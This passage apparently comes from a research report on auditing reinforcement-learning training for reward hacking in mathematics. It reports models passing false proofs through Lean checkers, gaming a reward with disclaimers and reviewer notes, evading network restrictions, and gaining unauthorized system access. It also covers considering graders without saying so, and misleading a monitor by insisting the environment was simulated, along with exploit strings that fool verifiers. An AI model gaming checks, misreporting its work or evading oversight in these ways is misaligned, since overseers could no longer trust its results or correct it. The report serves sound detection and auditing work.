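The exploit was clearly still far from universal. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model's direct mode failed on 635 of the 658 Putnam problems. Rute was surprised that the model didn't use `apply?` more, since it could have "solved" everything that way. Another user suggested that training hadn't gone on long enough.

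More reinforcement learning could have changed that quickly. DeepSeek sampled 32 proofs per theorem, and if 31 fail and one false proof passes, the standard GRPO formula gives the false proof an advantage of $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6. Reading a few proofs correctly would have been especially valuable at this early stage, when the average reward would hardly have moved.

### Telling a skill from an exploit

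DeepSeek's researchers had already done what a novelty ranking is meant to do. They noticed a device that was common in one model's outputs and absent from another's, and it led them to the right proofs to examine. But a reader would expect either a new skill or a new exploit to show up as a strange device that solves problems nobody else's model can solve, so describing the device more carefully wouldn't have told the researchers which it was.

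A reviewer can catch this kind of exploit by checking which step of the proof needs each assumption. If no step needs an assumption, the reviewer looks for a counterexample to the theorem without it, such as the matrix of 1s. A counterexample means that the proof has a gap, even if the checker accepted it. If there isn't one, the assumption may be redundant, which is common in formal statements. For instance, the matrix theorem assumes that $n$ is at least 1, although this already follows from the conditions on $a$ and $b$.

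A program can do part of this. When one user compiled the false miniF2F proof, apparently in a newer version of Lean, the output included a warning that the theorem's only assumption was unused. The theorem says that if some nonnegative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least as large as the number of them. Without the assumption that the product is 1, this is false, for example when all the numbers are zero.

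But such a warning can miss an unused assumption, as the matrix proof shows. The proof's first line splits the assumption about the block of 1s into several pieces, and the argument never uses any of them. A program that looks only for the assumption's name would count it as used. The proof produced no warnings in Lean 4.9.0.

The revised DeepSeek report includes a proof that exploited contradictory assumptions in the formal version of an olympiad combinatorics problem. Such a proof does use its assumptions, but only to reach the contradiction, so a reviewer also has to check whether the argument depends on what the theorem claims.

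### Other ways past a proof checker

Participants in the discussion also described exploits that no model was known to have used. David Xu redefined the notation for square roots so that Lean treated the square root of a number as the number itself. Lean accepted a one-word proof that the square root of 2 is 2. SafeVerify rejected the proof because the compiled statement no longer matched the reference. To use this trick, the policy must write text before the theorem, which some provers allow so that it can add helper lemmas. Xu also noted that Lean code can run operating-system commands, so a model could in principle tamper with the program that checks its proofs.

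Weak points outside the kernel still turn up. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described how a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a string function and its compiled code could be used to "prove" any statement in stable versions up to 4.33.1. The kernel was again not at fault. `#print axioms` showed that the proof relied on an extra axiom, which treats the compiled code's results as correct, so a verifier that allowed only the three standard axioms would not have rewarded it.

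## What labs and open-recipe teams report doing

DeepSeek's researchers read a few outputs from a finished model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search for exploits during training. The company published it on August 31, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The account covers production training in general and gives no separate figures for mathematics. A mathematics team could still run into the same difficulties, because these came mostly from flawed tasks and from reviewers who misjudged the tasks or couldn't keep up.

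### Three days of training discarded

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of the reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, both on tasks that mentioned a reviewer and on tasks that didn't. It also kept adding disclaimers and caveats, which earned a reward meant to encourage honesty. The team went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before it had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. An environment is a task together with the code that scores it, which in a mathematics run means a set of problems and its verifier.

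Here, people may have started reading outputs without an odd curve to prompt them. Anthropic describes what the outputs looked like and mentions no such curve, whereas in the two 2025 research runs people began reading because a curve had moved. But the company doesn't say whether a person or an automated monitor first noticed the notes, or how many outputs anyone had read by then.

The earlier checkpoint didn't have these habits, so they can't have gone unnoticed for much longer than three days. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on an open model from Prime Intellect, gives a pace of about 25 minutes per step, with 256 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. At that pace, three days of training would still produce about 700,000 rollouts over 173 steps. A team can go back only as far as its saved checkpoints, so it should keep one from each audit that found nothing wrong, along with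 the rollouts and the verifier version.

A note to a reviewer looks odd on a task that doesn't mention one. Auditors of a mathematics run can similarly look for text that appears where it can't affect the grade. If a run grades some problems with rules and others with a language model, the sentence "I have verified this result" can't influence a rule-based parser that reads only the final boxed answer. If the sentence still becomes common on the problems graded by rules, the policy may have learned it on the problems graded by the model and carried it over.

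The disclaimers would be harder for a reader to notice, because any single caveat may be honest. A reviewer is more likely to see the buildup by comparing early and late rollouts on the same problems. The episode is also a reason to audit rewards for good conduct as carefully as rewards for right answers.

### A month without environment changes

Anthropic had been building monitoring tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed only late in training that the model tended to exploit rewards. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and it had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for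 about a month. Each environment's owners used the time to test and fix it, and every fixed environment had to pass a rebuilt review before entering another run.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. The figure is a share of environments rather than of rewarded rollouts, and Anthropic doesn't say in how many of the flagged environments a model had used an exploit.

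If faults are spread across environments like this, auditors should read rollouts from every problem set. Suppose a run draws on 100 problem sets, and one small set supplies 0.1% of the rewarded rollouts, half of which contain an exploit. Reading 300 rewarded rollouts at random gives a 14% chance of finding an exploit, while reading the same number as three from each set raises the chance to 88%. Auditors then have to weight the results by the size of each set to estimate the overall exploit rate.

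A small flawed set may affect a model more than its share of the rewards suggests. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that quality reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model without this training didn't misbehave as much. But the experiment concentrated the flaws, so it can't show what one bad set among a hundred would do.

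The freeze also gave reviewers a fixed version to audit. If a team changes its parser the day after an audit, the audit provides little evidence about the new one. The audit record should therefore include the version of each problem set and verifier, and reviewers should check a small new sample after any change.

### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic admits that human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. It doesn't say how many correct flags they dismissed or why. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects that working more closely with the people responsible for the environments will make the flags more precise.

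The admission matters because most audit designs treat the human judgment as final. The tests for confirming an exploit protect against false alarms, but a team runs them only if someone takes the suspicion seriously. Once a reviewer dismisses a flag, the team may never look at the case again.

A second reviewer can reread a random sample of the dismissed cases, mixed with some confirmed ones, without seeing the first reviewer's rulings. Suppose reviewers have dismissed 150 flags, and a second reading of 30 of them finds that 3 flags were correct. An estimated 15 of the 150 flags were then correct, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 40. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that the dismissals need more attention.

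Dismissing a flag should also take as much work as upholding it. Otherwise reviewers may favor the easier answer, as people did in the experiment with emissions figures. Teams could require a test result with each dismissal. For example, a reviewer could try a suspected trick on 20 unrelated problems and record how often the verifier rewards the answer.

If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, the verifier keeps rewarding the exploit, which is worse than losing some good problems for a while because a flag was wrongly upheld. It is therefore safer to take flagged problems out of the run until someone has judged them, as Anthropic did during the freeze.

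Anthropic's other difficulty was that reward hacks and misconfigurations appeared faster than its staff could deal with them. If a team gets 60 flags a week and can judge 40, then after ten weeks 200 flags are waiting and a new one will take five weeks to reach a reviewer, which is longer than Reflection's entire four-week run. Reviewers could then start with the problems that have produced the most rewards since being flagged, because reviewing flags in order of arrival makes little sense with such a backlog. They could also group flags that share a cause, so that one ruling covers many.

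Neither measure helps for long if the number of flags keeps growing, so the team also has to limit how many new environments it adds. If one new environment in ten gets flagged and reviewers can judge 40 flags a week, the team can add at most 400 environments a week without creating a backlog.

### Training transcripts that a model summarized

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a much larger review of training outputs. The team sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Tools built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarized the transcripts in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

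Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut to the assigned task. The table gives the published rates. The last two columns are calculations that take "several hundred thousand" as 300,000.

| Behavior | Share of training episodes | Expected cases in 300,000 transcripts | Chance that 300 random readings include one |
|---|---|---|---|
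| Gaining more access than the task allowed | 0.2% | 600 | 45% |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | 0.05% | 150 | 14% |
| Succeeding | 0.01% | 30 | 3% |

People reading at random would probably have missed the successful attempts, which is a strong reason to screen transcripts with a model. But the 0.2% is the share the tool flagged. The account of the training review omits how many flagged cases people confirmed and whether anyone read transcripts the tool had rated unremarkable. The true rates could be higher if the tool missed cases, or lower if it flagged some wrongly.

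The card does give totals for the whole alignment assessment, which also included many tests outside training. Experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts by hand, and the work took many hundreds of hours of expert time. It is unclear how much of this work covered training transcripts, let alone mathematical ones.

Summaries reveal some exploits better than others. If a model downloads forbidden data, a competent summary will probably include that action. But a summary of a mathematics rollout might record only that the model counted the integers and answered 10,001, which gives the reader no reason to suspect that the verifier should have rejected the answer. For mathematics, the summarizing tool would need at least the reference answer and the verifier's verdict, and people would still have to read some full rollouts.

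Some of the milder habits on the card's list, such as silently reinterpreting problems with apparent typos and inventing missing input data, could easily occur in mathematics. If a typo has crept into a problem but the reference answer fits the original wording, a policy gets the reward for silently repairing the typo and nothing for solving the problem as written. A reviewer who makes the same repair without noticing may see nothing wrong with the rollout, but solving the problem exactly as written should reveal the mismatch.

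A separate 24-hour review, held before staff could use the model widely, produced the finding closest to an audit of mathematics. Its dozen or so quick checks included a look at recent behavior in the training environments. The team found that an early version sometimes invented completed steps or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs in hard mathematics. According to Anthropic, the model's competence made such cases harder, but still possible, to spot in transcripts. The card doesn't report whether any of these proofs earned a reward.

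To judge whether a model cheated knowingly, reviewers need to know how far they can rely on its written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that around 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes exposed the chain of thought to the training signal, which could teach a model to keep its real reasoning out of the text. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found a few training episodes in which it considered how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Reviewers should therefore base their label on the mathematics. An admission of cheating in the reasoning is useful evidence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model didn't knowingly cheat.

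The card's section on behavior during training mentions neither the notes to "the reviewer" nor the piled-up disclaimers, which Anthropic disclosed nearly five months later. That section's list of behaviors isn't exhaustive, and the rollback had removed the affected training. Still, anyone using system cards to learn how often audits catch exploits would have missed this case.

Finding an exploit also doesn't tell a team what it will lead to. While monitoring training, Anthropic had seen reward hacking that loosely resembled the reckless actions early versions later took in internal use, but it couldn't tell in advance how the hacking would carry over. In a follow-up to the August account, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the cybersecurity incidents revealed.

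### What open recipes disclose

Teams that publish open recipes often release their data, code and settings but disclose much less about what people read. The table lists the human inspection described in four accounts. It includes inspection of problems and finished models because few of the teams describe reading training rollouts.

| Source | What people examined | Readers | Number | How chosen | Finding |
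|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zouak and colleagues | Counterexamples from trained models | One author with graduate-level training | 177 | By verdict, across seeds and training setups | Four disputed verdicts, no evidence of reward hacking |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | Problems, before training | Human evaluators | A few hundred | Sampled from the remaining pool | Incomplete problems and irrelevant text |
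| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | Problems with solutions and answers, before training | Not stated | "A small set" | Sampled | Faults in two verifiers |
| *Olmo 3* | Behavior of candidate models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Undesirable behavior in two setups |
| *INTELLECT-3* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Correct answers that the rules rejected |

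Only Zouak and colleagues give an exact count of what they read. They started with hand-written tests for the checking programs, but dropped them and judged real outputs instead.

Before training began, people read a few hundred problems for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* and found some that nobody could answer as written. One consisted only of the words "Which number is greater than 0.7". These problems had already passed a difficulty filter, which kept a problem only if the model matched the stored answer in at least one of 16 attempts. The team suspects that the model had trained on similar examples or that the answers were easy to guess. In either case, the verifier could reward answers to questions that had no definite answer.

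The team then had two language models do the full check, with 32 votes on each problem. It kept any problem that received at least nine favorable votes, so a problem could stay in the data with 23 votes against it. This cutoff removed only about 1,000 to 2,000 problems. It may have been sensible if the models rejected many good problems, but the team doesn't report how often the models' votes matched the human evaluators' judgments.

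Reading a small set of solutions also helped the team choose a verifier. The team rejected one candidate that lost exponents when parsing answers and another that sometimes stalled. Small samples work well for finding faults this common. The team's published settings imply that its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model later produced about nine million training rollouts, but the sections on data and verifiers don't describe anyone reading a sample of them.

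Prime Intellect's team found that the rules in its mathematics environment rejected a "non-negligible fraction" of correct answers. According to *INTELLECT-3*, the team added a 7-billion-parameter judge that rechecks every answer the rules mark as wrong. The judge doesn't recheck answers the rules accept, so it can add rewards but not remove them. The verifier that accepted a lone brace in the run by Huang and colleagues also rechecked only the answers that rules had rejected.

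In a made-up example, 500 of 1,000 rollouts are correct. The rules accept 450 of these and one wrong answer, so 0.2% of the rewards are wrong. The judge then accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers that the rules rejected, but also about 25 (5%) of the remaining wrong ones, which raises the share of wrong rewards to about 5%. That could be a good trade if the new errors are random, but not if the policy can learn to cause them. To find out, reviewers would have to read the answers that only the judge accepted.

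The Olmo team relied on what it calls "vibe tests", in which people try out a model to look for faults that benchmarks don't cover. According to *Olmo 3*, these tests influenced the choice of the final model. When the team tried different limits on response length, benchmark scores barely changed, but testing in an internal demo revealed undesirable behavior in two of the setups. In such tests, people judge a finished checkpoint's behavior without checking which rollouts earned rewards, so they could easily miss a fault in the mathematics verifier.

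The same team reports that runs on a single kind of data, mathematics included, earned more training reward than a run on mixed data but didn't necessarily do better on later tests. The team suggests that mixing the data may have prevented some reward hacking, but it bases this on curves, and the extra reward could also have come from ordinary overfitting to the training problems. Reviewers could check for reward hacking by reading 300 rewarded rollouts from the mathematics run and 300 from the mathematics part of the mixed run. If they found 15 false positives in one sample and 3 in the other, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

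*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for training on science and mathematics questions, reports that an initial inspection of the data found wrong answer keys. The team then had one language model solve each question and another compare its answer with the stored one. About 80% of the questions passed on the first attempt. The rest got 4 more attempts and, if none matched, another 16. A single match was enough for a question to pass.

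This procedure is good at keeping hard questions but poor at removing wrong answers that come from a common mistake. If the solver makes the same mistake as the answer key in one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one match in 21 attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^{21} \approx 0.89$$

The wrong answers that remain are therefore the ones a policy is most likely to produce and be rewarded for. People checking the answer keys would do well to start with questions that passed only in the last round.

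Some teams report an exploit they encountered during training but say little about how they found it. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests AI agents rather than mathematics models, describes a policy that learned to overwhelm a model-based judge on search tasks. The team stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output. They also test their verifier on altered copies of correct solutions, after first establishing whether each copy is still valid.

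*ANCORA* (2026) reports a case closer to formal mathematics, in which a single policy trained alternately on mathematics problems and on tasks for Verus, a tool that checks whether a program meets a formal specification. The policy could pass a text-based check by turning part of the specification into a comment, which left it with less to prove. The team changed the check to restore the required specification before compiling, and started again. In the new run, the policy improved on the Verus tasks and did at least as well at mathematics. The paper says only that the first run "revealed a loophole". It doesn't say who noticed the loophole, at which step or in what sample, so another team can't tell whether a routine audit would have caught it.

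## What an audit costs, and what to leave to automatic screening

Nearly all of an audit's cost is the time people spend reading. If reviewers read $n$ rollouts, give $m$ of them a second reading and take $t$ minutes each time, the audit takes

$$H = \frac{t\,(n+m)}{60}$$

hours. At an assumed six minutes each, the 299 readings for a base rate of 1% take about 30 hours, and the 2,995 for a base rate of 0.1% take about 300.

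Six minutes is a guess for a rollout with a short final answer. No published study appears to have timed that task, but some report how long people took to judge whole solutions. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs written by models. The grading took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof, which usually covered the work of two experts, who each gave a score, a justification and the location of any errors. For *Hard2Verify*, people spent more than 500 hours labeling 200 olympiad solutions step by step, or about 2.5 hours per solution, including three rounds of review.

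In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 competition proofs in four weeks, about a tenth of them twice. The paper doesn't give hours, but if all 13 had worked 40 hours a week, which is unlikely, each grading would have taken about 22 minutes.

| Time per rollout | Basis | 299 rollouts | 2,995 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Assumption for short answers | 30 hours | 300 hours |
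| 22 minutes | Likely upper limit for Dekoninck and colleagues | 110 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 45 minutes | Gonzalez and colleagues, usually two experts | 224 hours | 2,250 hours |
| 2.5 hours | *Hard2Verify*, every step labeled and reviewed | 750 hours | 7,500 hours |

A team auditing long proofs should therefore budget several times the six-minute figure.

Published pay rates are scarcer. *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, paid experienced annotators $24 an hour. At that rate, 299 six-minute readings would cost about $720, and 2,995 would cost about $7,200. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports a price of about $15 per long chain of thought, with three annotators and two reviewers assigned to each. At that price, 299 rollouts would cost about $4,500. Mathematicians with PhDs would probably cost more than either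 rate.

An audit doesn't need a mathematician for every reading. *xVerify* (2025), which introduced the verifier of that name, had six people with bachelor's degrees do most of the answer matching and two with master's degrees handle the complex or disputed cases. *VerifyBench* (2025) used a third annotator only when the first two disagreed. But matching an answer to a reference is easier than finding out whether the reference is right, so an audit needs readers with stronger mathematical skills when its references are in doubt.

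### Where second readings are worth the money

Suppose each reviewer recognizes 70% of exploits. If a second reviewer independently reads all 299 rollouts, the two together recognize 91%, which is 1.3 times as many exploits for twice the hours. Spending the extra hours on 299 new rollouts would instead double the number found. Second readings make more sense for rollouts that the first reader found suspicious, plus a random sample to measure agreement. With 20 suspicious rollouts and 40 random ones, the total is 359 readings, or 36 hours.

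The random ones matter because careful readers still miss mistakes. In the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded, which implies that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time if their errors are independent. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake. If audits are similar, a count based on single readings is more likely to be too low than too high.

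Dekoninck and colleagues also gave their judges summaries in which a model, o4-mini, pointed out possible gaps in each proof without giving a verdict. The judges reported working faster and finding errors more accurately. Their grades agreed with o4-mini's no more often than before, so there was no sign that the summaries had biased them toward the model's opinion. Even so, the team left the summaries out of experiments in which o4-mini selected the proofs. An audit should likewise leave out summaries written by the model that sets the reward.

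### Reading only what a screen flags

A screen can be a text rule, a stricter second verifier or a language model. Let $p$ be the base rate, $s$ the share of exploits that the screen flags, and $f$ the share of other rollouts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real is then

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 rewarded rollouts are exploits, and an automatic screen flags 90% of the exploits and 2% of the other rollouts. It flags 2,088 rollouts, of which 90 (4.3%) are exploits. Reading 68 flagged rollouts chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit. This takes about 7 hours, compared with 300 hours to get the same chance by sampling from the full pool.

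| Exploits flagged | Other rollouts flagged | Total flags | Real ones | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2,088 | 90 | 68 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 590 | 90 | 19 |
| 30% | 2% | 2,028 | 30 | 202 |
| 2% | 2% | 2,000 | 2 | 2,995 |
| 0% | 2% | 1,998 | 0 | No number is enough |

For a rare exploit, the gain over random reading is roughly $s/f$, so even a mediocre screen saves a lot of work if it raises few false alarms.

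The last row shows the dangerous case, because a rule that compares the extracted answer with the reference answer will never flag a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference. Reviewers who read the 68 flags will find only false alarms and could easily conclude that the run is clean, while all 100 exploits are among the 98,002 rollouts that nobody looked at.

Reading some unflagged rollouts is the only protection against this, and it is limited. A random sample of 299 has a 26% chance of including at least one of the 100 exploits. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 2,900 readings, nearly as many as with no screen. But if reviewers find no exploits in the 299, they can rule out a failure that leaves exploits in 1% or more of the unflagged pool. If they find one, the estimate is about 330 unflagged exploits, which is imprecise but a good reason to distrust the screen. Reading 68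 flagged and 299 unflagged rollouts takes about 37 hours.

A team can also test the screen by mixing known exploits from earlier runs into the pool. If the screen flags 45 of 50, its true catch rate for exploits of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. The test doesn't measure how well the screen catches kinds of exploit that nobody has seen.

### What a model costs as a screen

Automatic screening can cost more than human reading. Dekoninck and colleagues report that grading 292 proofs cost $117.77 with GPT-5 and $3.79 with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. At those 2025 prices, screening 100,000 rollouts of similar length would cost about $40,000 with GPT-5 and $1,300 with Qwen. The GPT-5 screen would cost more than five times as much as the 2,995 human readings it was meant to replace.

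The cheaper model is still worth using, although it would do worse than the screen in the worked example. It judged 81.8% of the proofs correctly. If it were equally likely to misjudge right and wrong proofs, it would flag about 18% of the sound rollouts, and reviewers would need to do about 670 readings instead of 68. Those readings would cost around $1,600, bringing the total to $2,900, compared with $7,200 for random reading.

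More recent evidence also favors cheap models. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared three cheap open-weight judges with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 olympiad proofs. Two of the three agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as the expensive models did, and cost between a quarter and a hundredth as much.

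Grayzel also tested ways of combining the three judges' verdicts on 1,000 proofs. A majority vote accepted the largest share of correct proofs, 91.2%. Passing only the proofs that all three judges accepted gave the highest precision, 0.855, but human graders had still failed about one in seven of those proofs. A screen should use this stricter rule and flag any proof that at least one judge rejects. The judges had a reference proof and a grading rubric for every problem, which a training run may lack.

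### Why agreement on ordinary answers doesn't carry over

A model that agrees closely with people can still accept an obviously wrong answer, which is a reason not to let it do all the reading. GPT-5 judged 89.3% of the competition proofs correctly in one pass and 90.8% by majority vote, about the same as the 90.4% agreement between human judges. GPT-4o's labels matched those of two annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers with a kappa of 0.93, but GPT-4o also accepted a lone colon as the answer to one in ten MATH problems.

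These results are compatible because ordinary answers contain almost no exploits. If a model judges 999 ordinary answers correctly and one exploit incorrectly, it agrees with people 99.9% of the time and has a kappa of about 0.998, but it has missed the only exploit in the sample. During training, an auditing model that misses the same exploit as the verifier will approve more and more of the output as the exploit spreads.

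Searching for proofs that a model approves can have the same effect as training against that model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It submitted proofs for all six problems after a selection panel had approved them. Official graders gave four of the proofs full marks and the other two one point out of seven each, although two separate model-based evaluations had credited both of those proofs. Six problems are a tiny sample, but a search that keeps only approved proofs will tend to keep flawed ones that the evaluators mistake for correct.

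Automatic judges also showed weaknesses on difficult proofs in other recent tests. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while experts passed 67.7%. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 averaged 89.7% accuracy across correct and incorrect solutions, while Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that rewarded "Thought Process:", averaged 61.1%. Weak judges in *Hard2Verify* marked nearly every step as correct.

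Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions and tested 20 models as graders. Two experts agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the human grades, although the experts gave the same score on the 0–7 scale only 58% of the time. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used human grading for all its main results, even though its automatic grader was a reasonable substitute.

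Asking a model directly whether a response is an exploit has been tested less. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two such judges matched human annotators on 48 of 60 labels. The tasks weren't mathematical, and 60 labels on 30 responses are too few to predict with much confidence how such judges would do in an audit.

Newer models aren't always safer as verifiers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models released that year, using the same prompt and 471 mathematics problems for both. Qwen3.6-35B accepted an opening brace as the answer to 84.7% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and it never accepted any of the other strings. A team can't tell from a model's age or general ability whether it will accept such strings, but can test for this in an afternoon.

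### Testing the verifier before anyone reads

Testing a verifier with generated wrong answers takes little computing power. Ray's experiments, published in June 2026, ran in plain Python on one machine. The added checks cut false positives on the 120 wrong mathematical answers from 83% to zero, though the check for contradictory final answers made no difference. In 94 of 100 trials against the original faulty verifiers, an automatic search found a rewarded wrong answer within two attempts.

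A zero on such a test covers only the answers somebody thought to generate. It can also mean that the verifier failed to parse the answers. In the same study, a checker for structured data accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. The test therefore also needs correct answers and a count of parsing failures.

Ray tested two existing mathematics verifiers on 60 wrong answers and 40 correct ones. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the wrong answers, and a stricter checker built on SymPy accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but the stricter checker failed to parse 24 of the 100 inputs, compared with 10 for Math-Verify. In all 10 cases where the verifiers disagreed, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, so someone still has to decide whether that should count.

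To predict which of a verifier's faults a policy will exploit first, Lyu and colleagues use a quantity they call exposure. If the policy writes $N$ rollouts per step, a share $h$ of them use a trick, and the verifier accepts a share $v$ of those, then

$$\text{exposure} = N\,h\,v$$

is the number of times the trick earns a reward per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and works 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% and works 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first one sooner even though the verifier resists it better.

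Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. The policy exploited a trick in 12 runs. The first trick to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would be exploited. A verifier with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in one of three.

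The team first had to teach the policy the 14 tricks, because only 19 of its 174,760 natural responses used any of them. Without this step, runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A stronger policy may develop tricks that aren't on the list. The audit took about 12 hours on a modest GPU, so a team can repeat it for every new judge and starting policy.

These experiments also suggest caution after a repair. When the researchers repeated two of the runs with the dominant trick blocked, another trick replaced it, delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

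Exploits became established only on hard problems, where a rewarded rollout has a larger advantage. Auditors should therefore measure how often the policy uses each exploit on hard problems, and read more rollouts from those problems early in the run.

### Text rules, internal probes and exact labels

Some researchers hope to detect exploits from a model's internal activity instead of its text, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. One small experiment with a half-billion-parameter model used a reward program with a planted fault. The task was to evaluate sums containing minus signs, but the program also rewarded the answer obtained by treating every minus as a plus.

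The policy never found the fault by itself. Once the prompt included the wrong value as a hint, the policy stopped calculating within about five steps and copied the hint every time. A probe then scored 0.998 at separating exploits from honest work, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it did little better than chance before the policy had written anything. A rule that compared the answer with the hint scored 100%, and anyone reading the rollout could see the copying.

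A probe would be more useful for detecting an exploit that comes with a plausible derivation. The experiment required several lines of working, which was meant to produce such an exploit, but the policy learned to do the arithmetic properly instead. The experiment used one small model and single runs, so it is weak evidence about probes in general. It does support trying the text rule first, since it takes little compute.

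Exact labels would make both readers and probes unnecessary, but they exist only for narrow tasks. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can compute exactly which features of a request determined the decision. This program scored every rollout while a deliberately flawed verifier set the reward.

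One flawed verifier checked that an explanation cited enough features to justify the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The trained model padded its explanations with irrelevant features, in one case citing eight when only three mattered. The flawed verifier gave these explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Their word count didn't increase, so a length check would have missed the padding.

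In tests on prepared examples, a language-model judge preferred the worse of two explanations about 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the verifier that rewarded padding. The model trained against the judge scored 0.865, close to the 0.871 average for training on exact scores. But that was a single run, and the damage from padding varied widely when the team repeated the experiments with other software and models.

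The faults in tolerance rules and reference answers show that verifiers in mathematics are not always exact, though the paper's introduction treats them as if they were. A program can label every rollout in simple arithmetic, but not in olympiad problems, because it can't list all the ways to solve them. An audit team could still use tasks with exact labels to measure how well its reviewers detect exploits. If they read 100 rollouts with known labels and recognize 70% of the exploits, the team can use that rate in its sample-size calculation, at least for exploits of that kind.

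### A scan of 481 million transcripts

The largest published search of this type looked for access to real computer systems instead of mathematical exploits. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the open internet. The initial search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

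Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan, which Anthropic reported in September, found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

At six minutes each, people would have needed 48 million hours to read everything and 920,000 hours to read only the flagged items. Only automatic screening can cover that much, and wide coverage protects against the earlier mistake of leaving out a relevant set. It is much less useful for estimating how many incidents the screen missed. The screen caught all four known incidents, which is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 47% even if the four were a random sample of all incidents. They weren't a random sample, because they were the ones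 earlier searches had already found.

The first stage suited its target because a model that reaches the internet will usually leave an address in the transcript. Some mathematical exploits leave an equally clear trace, such as an extracted integer that differs from the reference. An unsound argument that reaches the right answer leaves no such trace, so scanning more rollouts with the same rule won't reveal it.

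The reasoning in a rollout can also mislead a model used as a screen. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the monitored model's actions, because that model firmly asserted in its written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A confident derivation might mislead a mathematics screen in the same way, so it makes sense to run the screen twice, once on the full rollout and once on just the problem, the final answer and the reference answer.

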